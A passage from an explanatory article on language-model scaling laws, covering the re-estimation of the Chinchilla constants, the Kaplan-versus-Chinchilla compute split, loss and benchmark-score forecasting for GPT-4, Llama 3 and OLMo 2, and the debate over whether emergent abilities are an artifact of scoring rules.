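| Gopher | Re-estimated | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | Re-estimated | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text | Re-estimated | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

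(Rounding makes some rows differ from their sums by 0.001.)

A drop of 0.12 in loss multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by $e^{0.12}$, or about 1.13. The typical probability rises from 14.4 to 16.3 percent with the published constants, and from 13.9 to 15.2 percent with the re-estimated ones.

Two faults explain the difference between the fits. The original fitting software stopped before reaching the best values, as one of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded constants, the gain is 0.115, so rounding accounts for about a quarter of the gap between 0.12 and 0.09.

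The early stop also made the published uncertainty far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow margins would have required about 600,000 training runs. It also led to bad advice about how much data to use, since the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. For a model with a trillion parameters, DeepMind's formula gave 94 trillion tokens, while its training-curve method gave 21 trillion. The re-estimated constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla.

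### Two rules for dividing compute

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a very different split. In their experiments, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent and doubling the text cut it by about 6 percent, as long as nothing else was the bottleneck. But when they looked for the best model at each level of compute, its size grew as $C^{0.73}$ and its training text only as $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under DeepMind's rule, both would grow by a factor of about 3.2.

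Developers largely followed the earlier rule. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 1.4. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to DeepMind's rule had the same benefit as multiplying compute by 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2, and by four for one the size of PaLM. An accurate forecast of a model's loss doesn't show that the training method was the best one. GPT-3's loss was close to the predicted line, but dividing the same compute better between parameters and training tokens would have lowered it.

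Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations eventually contradicted each other. Their rule increased the training text so slowly as compute grew that the predicted loss would drop below what that much text could support. They estimated that this would happen at around $10^{12}$ parameters and nearly $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in its text. Chinchilla used almost that much compute, and later models have used hundreds of times more. If text instead grows as $C^{0.5}$, where $C$ is compute, the limit set by the data falls almost as fast as the predicted loss, so the contradiction nearly disappears.

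DeepMind blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually reduce it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so loss measured early in training came before most of the reduction and made short runs look worse than they could have been.

Later experiments didn't support this explanation. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then changed the setup one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent for model size after each step.

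| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original of 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The starting point corresponds to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before they adjusted it to 0.73.)

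The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the experiment and about 90 percent for the smallest. Warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in the original setup regardless of model size, so the smallest models needed extra text to get through it. Their weights were also adjusted only a few hundred times, because the software processed half a million tokens before each adjustment. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run changed the exponent by only about 0.03, though DeepMind had offered the mismatch as the explanation.

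*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up much of a very small model. Pearce and Song used the re-estimated version of DeepMind's formula to simulate models in the size range used in 2020, and left out the same parameters. This gave an exponent of 0.78, although the formula itself implies 0.51. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with the embedding parameters included and 0.74 without them.

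All these faults affect small models most, so they change the slope of the fitted line without making it look less straight. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the misleading exponent, the fit had an R² of at least 0.998.

### Forecasts made before the result

GPT-4 provided the best-known test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to smaller models trained in the same way, where $b$ is negative and $c$ is the irreducible loss. The largest of these runs used no more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula needs only compute because the training recipe already fixed how to divide it. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, and made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. On the published graph, GPT-4's final loss lies on the predicted curve.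 (OpenAI also predicted a coding score, using runs with up to a thousandth of the compute.)

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that the smallest models on the graph used about one ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute. This gave OpenAI a wide range of results to extrapolate from. But the company gave no figure for the error and kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

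Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has published a forecast that is easier to check. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one model in its Delphi series, the team registered a prediction in advance for the loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and took $10^{23}$ operations to train. The forecast used 300 times less compute than training the model did and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss.

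The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to models of particle collisions, using runs of up to $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. For five models trained after the fit, the average error was 0.26 percent and the largest 0.66 percent.

Such percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible and therefore easy to predict. In the worked example, 100 times the compute lowers the loss by only 6.3 percent with the published constants and 4.4 percent with the re-estimated ones. An error of 1 percent would be about a sixth to a quarter of that reduction. Marin's error of 0.2 percent would be less than a twentieth of it, which is accurate enough for planning.

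### Where loss forecasts break

The easiest fault for developers to fix is poor tuning of the small runs. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the lowest levels of compute, but hardly at all at the highest. Without this work, the small models perform worse than they should, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too optimistic. Once they had tuned every model size, their curve extrapolated well to a model with 901 million parameters, while the curves from most of their less careful setups extrapolated poorly.

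The irreducible loss makes forecasting harder because no one can observe it directly, but forecasts are worst when they leave it out. In the worked example, a pure power law with the 2020 exponent of 0.05 would take Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.54, which is below the irreducible loss in either fit. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) measures this error on Pythia, a public series of language models. A power law without this floor, fitted to five smaller models, predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor reduced the average error from 22 percent to 6 percent on one version of the series and to 10 percent on the other.

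An error in the estimated floor matters more the further a prediction is from the data. The two sets of constants for DeepMind's formula have floors 0.13 apart, but their predictions for Chinchilla differ by only 0.04. The predictions differ by 0.07 at ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text, and by 0.11 at a thousand times. Errors in the exponents also have a larger effect further from the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends holding back some of the small runs to test the fit and checking the remaining errors for a pattern, which would suggest that the slope or floor is changing.

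Curves can bend for other reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range and got different slopes, which suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than predicted. A more flexible formula can capture some of this. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fits DeepMind's models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicts the loss of 24 larger ones. The average error is 1.34 percent with a power law and 0.79 percent with a curved surface. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* goes further by smoothly joining several power-law segments. But developers can only fit a bend that has already begun to affect their data.

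A new architecture needs its own curve. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. Both predicted tokens near the start of a passage equally well, but LSTMs did worse on later ones, so a curve fitted to one design would have given the wrong loss for the other.

Repeated data also changes the curve, because a model learns less from text it has already seen. DeepMind's formula comes from runs that made less than one full pass through their data, so it can't predict how much a second or tenth pass would help. Developers who run short of fresh text will need to know that. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers a formula that accounts for repetition. The paper fits the formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then uses it to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger,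 with as many as 64 passes through the data. The typical error was about 8 percent, more than the whole gain from 100 times the compute in the worked example, although the paper describes the result as transferring cleanly.

### How well small runs predict large ones today

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters can give reliable scaling laws if the search for good training settings is unusually thorough. Many researchers had concluded that such models were too small. The team fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. At each size, they tried different combinations of training settings and kept the best. With 4 or 16 combinations, no law was visible. With 64, it appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the larger model's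 loss.

Small models need this search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. To have a 95 percent chance of getting that close, a developer would need about 37 random tries at the smaller size and ten at the larger. Even then, at four characters per token, the loss per token could be above the best possible by as much as about 0.28, more than twice the gain in the worked example.

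Which parameters were counted mattered much less. Lourie and colleagues tried six definitions and got a reasonable law from each. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's finding, because a formula can predict loss well over a limited range and still give a misleading exponent for the best model size.

The search is practical because small models take so little compute to train. If text grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 1,000 runs with 34 million or 65,000 runs with 4 million.

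Even with good tuning, distant forecasts can be unreliable. The test model had about eight times the parameters of the largest model in the fit and used roughly 60 times the compute. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate curves to independent samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. OpenAI and Marin extrapolated much further in compute, but they used established recipes, and Marin, at least, included much larger models in its fit.

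Even when researchers only want to choose between two designs, small runs may not show which will be better at larger sizes, because the answer can depend on what they assume about the irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues examined a question that had once taken researchers nearly three years to resolve, which was whether a transformer should normalize its internal numbers (keep them in a steady range) before or after each processing step. Normalizing before was easier to tune and gave a lower loss over the sizes they tested, in agreement with current practice. When they let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed at some larger size, beyond which normalizing after had the lower predicted loss, but when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, the curves never crossed. They judged the designs by the results near the sizes they had tested, where the curves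 were reliable.

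## From predicted loss to predicted test scores

A forecast of loss doesn't tell a developer how many test questions a model will answer correctly. The usual method for getting from one to the other has two steps:

1. Predict the new model's loss from its planned size, training text or compute.
2. Convert that loss into a score, using a curve fitted to the losses and scores of existing models.

For step 1, many forecasters prefer task loss, which covers only the correct answers to the test's questions, to loss on general text. They give the model a question followed by the correct answer and measure how little probability it assigns to that answer. Task loss can fall well before the model starts getting questions right, so forecasters can use data from small models.

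### Why the same error can be harmless or serious

The curve in step 2 is usually S-shaped:

$$\text{score}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $b$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is the difference between $b$ and the highest possible score, $L_0$ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and $k$ sets the steepness. A model with a high loss can only guess, and no model can score above 100 percent, so the curve is flat at both ends and steep in between.

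Suppose a test has four choices per question, so guessing scores 25 percent. Suppose also that $a$ is 75 points, $k$ is 10, $L_0$ is 1.00, and the forecast of loss is always 0.05 too high.

| Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted score | Actual score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.45 | 25.5% | 25.8% | 0.3 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 62.5% | 71.7% | 9.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.2 |

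At the midpoint the slope is $ak/4$, which here is nearly 2 points for every 0.01 of loss. Near the ends the curve flattens, so a forecaster could get the loss badly wrong and still predict the score almost perfectly. A good score forecast is therefore strong evidence for the method only if the score was in the middle of the curve.

The curve's flat lower end also prevents forecasters from extrapolating from models that all score at chance, because curves with very different midpoints fit those scores equally well.

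### Forecasts for GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2

For GPT-4's coding ability, OpenAI left out the loss and worked directly from compute. The test was HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and the pass rate for a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

$$-\,\text{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

where $C$ is compute, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants, and the mean is over problems. The left-hand side behaves much like a loss. It is 0.69 for a problem that the model solves half the time, and zero for one that it always solves.

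OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended and based them on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result fell on the predicted curve. According to OpenAI, the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The company gave no figures for the errors.

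This success is narrower than it sounds because the formula works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. The logarithm of a zero pass rate is infinite, and a very low pass rate takes too many attempts to measure. The forecast therefore excludes problems that none of the small models can solve, which are the ones a forecaster would most like to know about. GPT-4 scored 67 percent on HumanEval as a whole, but OpenAI published no forecast of that score.

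Meta used the two-step method to predict how Llama 3 would score on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. According to *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Meta first found the best model size for each of several small compute budgets, then predicted task loss from compute, and then converted the loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the finished model scored 96.9 percent after fine-tuning. The curve is nearly flat that close to the ceiling, which made the score easy to predict. In a more routine use of such predictions, Meta trained small models on different mixtures of web text, code and mathematics to predict how a large model trained on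 each mixture would perform.

Bhagia and colleagues applied the method to a harder task, predicting scores on eight multiple-choice tests with little compute. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the amount of text given by DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter. They then predicted the scores of two models from the openly published OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the two target models combined.

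They predicted task loss with DeepMind's three-term formula, fitted separately for each test. For the second step, they used about 1,400 checkpoints, copies of the small models saved during training. The score forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Predicting scores directly from parameters and text, without predicting loss first, gave average errors of more than 30 points.

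The table shows the results for the larger target. The slopes come from the fitted curves, using $ak/4$.

| Test | Questions | Steepest slope (points per 0.01 of loss) | Error in task loss | Error in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 14,042 | 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue) | 10,042 | 2.3 | 1.2% | 2.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.6 | 2.7% | 0.9 |
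| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.1 | 3.6% | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 0.5 | 18.5% | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 2,376 | 0.7 | 16.0% | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 1,172 | 1.2 | 9.4% | 11.1 |

The errors in predicted loss and predicted score are only weakly related. On CommonsenseQA the loss forecast was off by 18.5 percent, but the score forecast was off by only 3.5 points because the curve relating loss to score is shallow. On OpenBookQA the loss forecast was nearly right, but the score forecast was still off by 3.7 points. That test has only 500 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone. HellaSwag has by far the steepest curve, so predicting its score required an accurate loss forecast, and the loss forecast was accurate.

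Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the largest ladder model's task loss varied across its last ten checkpoints. Tests with more variation tended to have larger errors in the loss-to-score step, with a correlation of 0.82, so a developer can get some warning of which forecasts will fail before training the large model. The researchers also used the ladder to predict the scores of a model with 32 billion parameters, trained with over 200 times the ladder's total compute. The errors were larger overall, but on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa they stayed within 3 points.

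All these results depend on the test format. The software computed the loss of each possible answer and counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Usually a large model is given all the choices and outputs a letter. The ladder didn't help in that format because its models are so small that they often guess. Even the 7-billion-parameter target guessed for about the first 70,000 of its 928,000 training steps. To forecast its final MMLU score, the team needed checkpoints from the first half of the target's own training. That forecast was only 0.3 points off, but a developer who waits that long has already spent half the training budget.

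### Where the link between loss and scores breaks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined others' published evidence that test scores are predictable. A 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues covered 46 tests. On 18 of them (39 percent), scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

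The 39 percent reflects a strict standard, because Lourie and colleagues called a test predictable only if its scores were close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They put tests with an S-shaped rise in a separate "breakthrough" category, because such a rise is hard to extrapolate from its early part. Gadre's team had found individual tests hard to predict and had forecast the average error over 17 of them instead. An average is easier to predict, but forecasting it doesn't show which abilities a model will have.

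Some of the irregularity came from the experiments rather than the tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a group with a wider range of losses did show a trend. CommonsenseQA gave a clean curve in one study and an erratic one in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. This is only partly reassuring, because forecasters often won't know whether their own experiment is causing the irregularity.

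The relationship between loss and test scores also depends on the text used to measure loss. Models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

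The ladder may have worked as well as it did because its models were trained on the same text as the targets. In their 2026 paper on small experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even if the size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer change. But companies change their data between generations, so a curve fitted to last year's models may not fit this year's.

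Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced to the wrong answers. Task loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. The score depends on whether any wrong answer has a higher probability. In this invented example, a larger model improves its loss on a question and loses the point:

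| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 | Right |
| Larger | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 | Wrong |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests and measured how closely the score on each question correlated with compute at each stage of scoring. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed answers, right and wrong, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40 percent. Marking each question right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other tests showed the same pattern.

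Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another affects the score only if one of them is a close rival to the correct answer. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer on every question. It is unclear whether this can be done, because for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

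Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, using a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. The average relative error in converting loss to score fell from 3.6 percent to 2.75 percent, but the complete forecast got worse and was off by about 5 points on average. The new loss varied so little that small errors in predicting it, the first step of the forecast, became large errors in the predicted score. On PIQA, which has two choices per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to a score of 83 percent, so each difference of 0.01 corresponded to about 8 points.

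HumanEval has no list of wrong answers, so it avoids this problem. But forecasts for other kinds of test can still be wrong. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 reversed the downward trend of its smaller predecessors on Hindsight Neglect, a test from a competition to find tasks where larger models do worse. Anyone extrapolating from those earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

### Three newer approaches

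In 2026, researchers proposed several alternatives to fitting a single curve from loss to average score. These methods work in different ways and need quite different data.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, use a neural network to forecast the scores of other neural networks. They trained it on 144 published training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. It takes the scores from the first 20 percent of a new run, along with the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest. The mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task.

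The two methods in this comparison had different information. Hu and colleagues gave the S-shaped curves the true future loss, which no real forecaster would have, while their network received the new model's own early scores. A version given only those scores, without losses or token probabilities, still achieved about 90 percent of the improvement, so most of the gain came from the early scores.

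The method therefore can't forecast a model that nobody has started training, but it can help a developer decide which of two runs to continue. It picked the eventual winner 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the S-shaped curves. It also passed a test on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which is newer than its data and has a different architecture from the models it learned from. The S-shaped curves' errors were around four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones.

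In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Arkil Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a better predictor of test scores than loss on general text. They run a model over an expert's worked solution to a problem and measure its predictions at each token, such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's top five and how uncertain the model is. Ten such measures and eight ways of weighting the tokens give 80 candidate metrics. The idea is that a model too weak to solve a problem may still assign high probability to a good next step, and that this ability grows smoothly.

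The method needs expert solutions to problems like those in the test. People could write them, but in these experiments stronger AI models wrote them. The method also needs a way to choose among the 80 metrics, because no single one worked best everywhere.

Patel and colleagues tested the new metrics' forecasts on one training run of OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted the scores on ten tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points with the new metrics, compared with 5.9 with loss on general text and 5.5 with compute. But the new metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, and on ARC Easy their error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for loss.

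The test also used later checkpoints of the same model rather than later models. A separate experiment used the metrics to rank 18 models from six families on difficult reasoning tests that weren't used to choose the metrics. This ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss. The result is useful for choosing among existing models, but it doesn't show that the metrics can predict a larger model's score.

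Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Models with the same pretraining can end up with very different scores because developers fine-tune them in different ways. The average includes many poor attempts, so the researchers fit an S-shaped curve that about 98 percent of models should fall on or below. The fitting penalty is $0.98u$ for a model $u$ points above the curve and $0.02u$ for a model $u$ points below it. A model above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much penalty as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up towards the best models without letting a few outliers determine it.

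This approach requires scores for thousands of models and an estimate of the compute used to train each one. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from a public leaderboard for open models, and evaluated another 2,400 models themselves. They estimated that models trained with $10^{24}$ operations could reach 83 percent on an instruction-following test, 54 percent on hard competition mathematics and 42 percent on the science test GPQA.

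It also has the most thorough test on later models. The team split the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to each period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a curve set uselessly high would have every model under it and be off by exactly 2 points, while an error of 2 points in the other direction would mean twice as many models above the curve as intended. The researchers also found that the fitting penalty, which does count against a curve that is too high, stayed stable on the same four benchmarks.

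Over all six benchmarks, accounting for compute reduced the error in coverage by less than one might expect, from 3.6 percentage points with a flat line to 2.2 with the S-shaped curve. The checks also covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so they tested whether the curve holds over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

Mathematics was the main exception. Newer models kept exceeding the old curve, and still did when Zhang and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026. They also estimated that, from the start of the data to the end, the best score attainable by a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on hard competition mathematics and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. Some of the rise may reflect extra compute, since developers now train models of a given size on much more text. But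 the curve for mathematics also moved at fixed compute, so forecasts based on the old curve would have been too low.

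## Why abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly

Forecasters can't extrapolate from models that all score at chance, so the first model to do better surprises them. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) calls it a paradox that developers can predict a large model's loss but not which specific things the model will be able to do. Three-digit addition is the paper's clearest example. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

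Loss fell smoothly over the same range. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season. A single task makes up such a small part of all text that it hardly affects the average loss. Suppose one token in a million belongs to the answer to an arithmetic problem. If a larger model cut the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero, its average loss would fall by only 0.000005, far too little to see on a graph.

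### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance up to some scale, then rise well above chance. The evidence comes from published results for several model families, including GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Many of the tasks belong to BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests.

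| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in 8-digit addition, after finetuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning in math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
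| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Larger models may succeed at a task that smaller ones fail, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design, which processes text only from left to right, and suggested building a model of similar size that used context in both directions. PaLM kept the left-to-right design and scored above chance once it was large enough.

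The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

Gaps between model sizes can make a rise look more abrupt than it was. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so these results don't show how quickly addition improved between those sizes.

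### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Many of these tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such scoring rules create many of the reported jumps. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent. If $\ell = -\ln p$ is the loss per token, then

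$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^{\,n} = e^{-n\ell}.$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

For ten-token answers, raising the accuracy per token from 50 to 80 percent adds only about 11 percentage points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent adds about 55. A model can therefore improve for a long time with almost no effect on its score. GPT-3's jump on addition problems looks less dramatic when measured by accuracy per token. If each answer took four tokens, an increase from 53 to 95 percent per token would raise the score from about 8 to about 80 percent.

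A short test can hide early progress. A model that gets 0.1 percent of answers right has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions. A tester would need roughly 3,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four versions of GPT-3, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When answers were long, scores for whole answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance on whole answers. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts, although errors in real answers aren't independent.

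They next looked at published results from BIG-Bench. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those two rules. More convincingly, the jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappeared when the researchers scored the same tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities.

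Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. One family of networks reconstructed pictures with steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

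### What smoother scoring doesn't remove

A user who asks for a sum usually needs the whole answer to be right. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that all-or-nothing scores may therefore matter more in practice than smooth ones. In the ten-token example, the model goes from useless to fairly reliable as its accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.99, whichever score a researcher plots.

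Smooth measures could still give advance warning, but researchers devised these ones after seeing the jumps. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability shows that the approach can work beforehand, at least for problems that small models sometimes solve. Forecasting is much harder when no one knows what to measure. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. No obvious smooth measure would predict when a future model would start to make a significant difference in such an experiment.

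Schaeffer and colleagues warned readers not to conclude from their result that language models can't have emergent abilities. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives overstated the result when it wrote that the idea of emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, criticize the smoother scores. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to measure arithmetic skill by the number of wrong digits, but forecasters can still use that number if it falls predictably.

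Berti and colleagues also cite tasks on which Wei's team had found jumps even when answers could earn partial credit, including French-to-English translation. The translation result is weak evidence because it used BLEU, a score based on the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference version. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

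Exams provide better evidence. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, and still found a jump on both.

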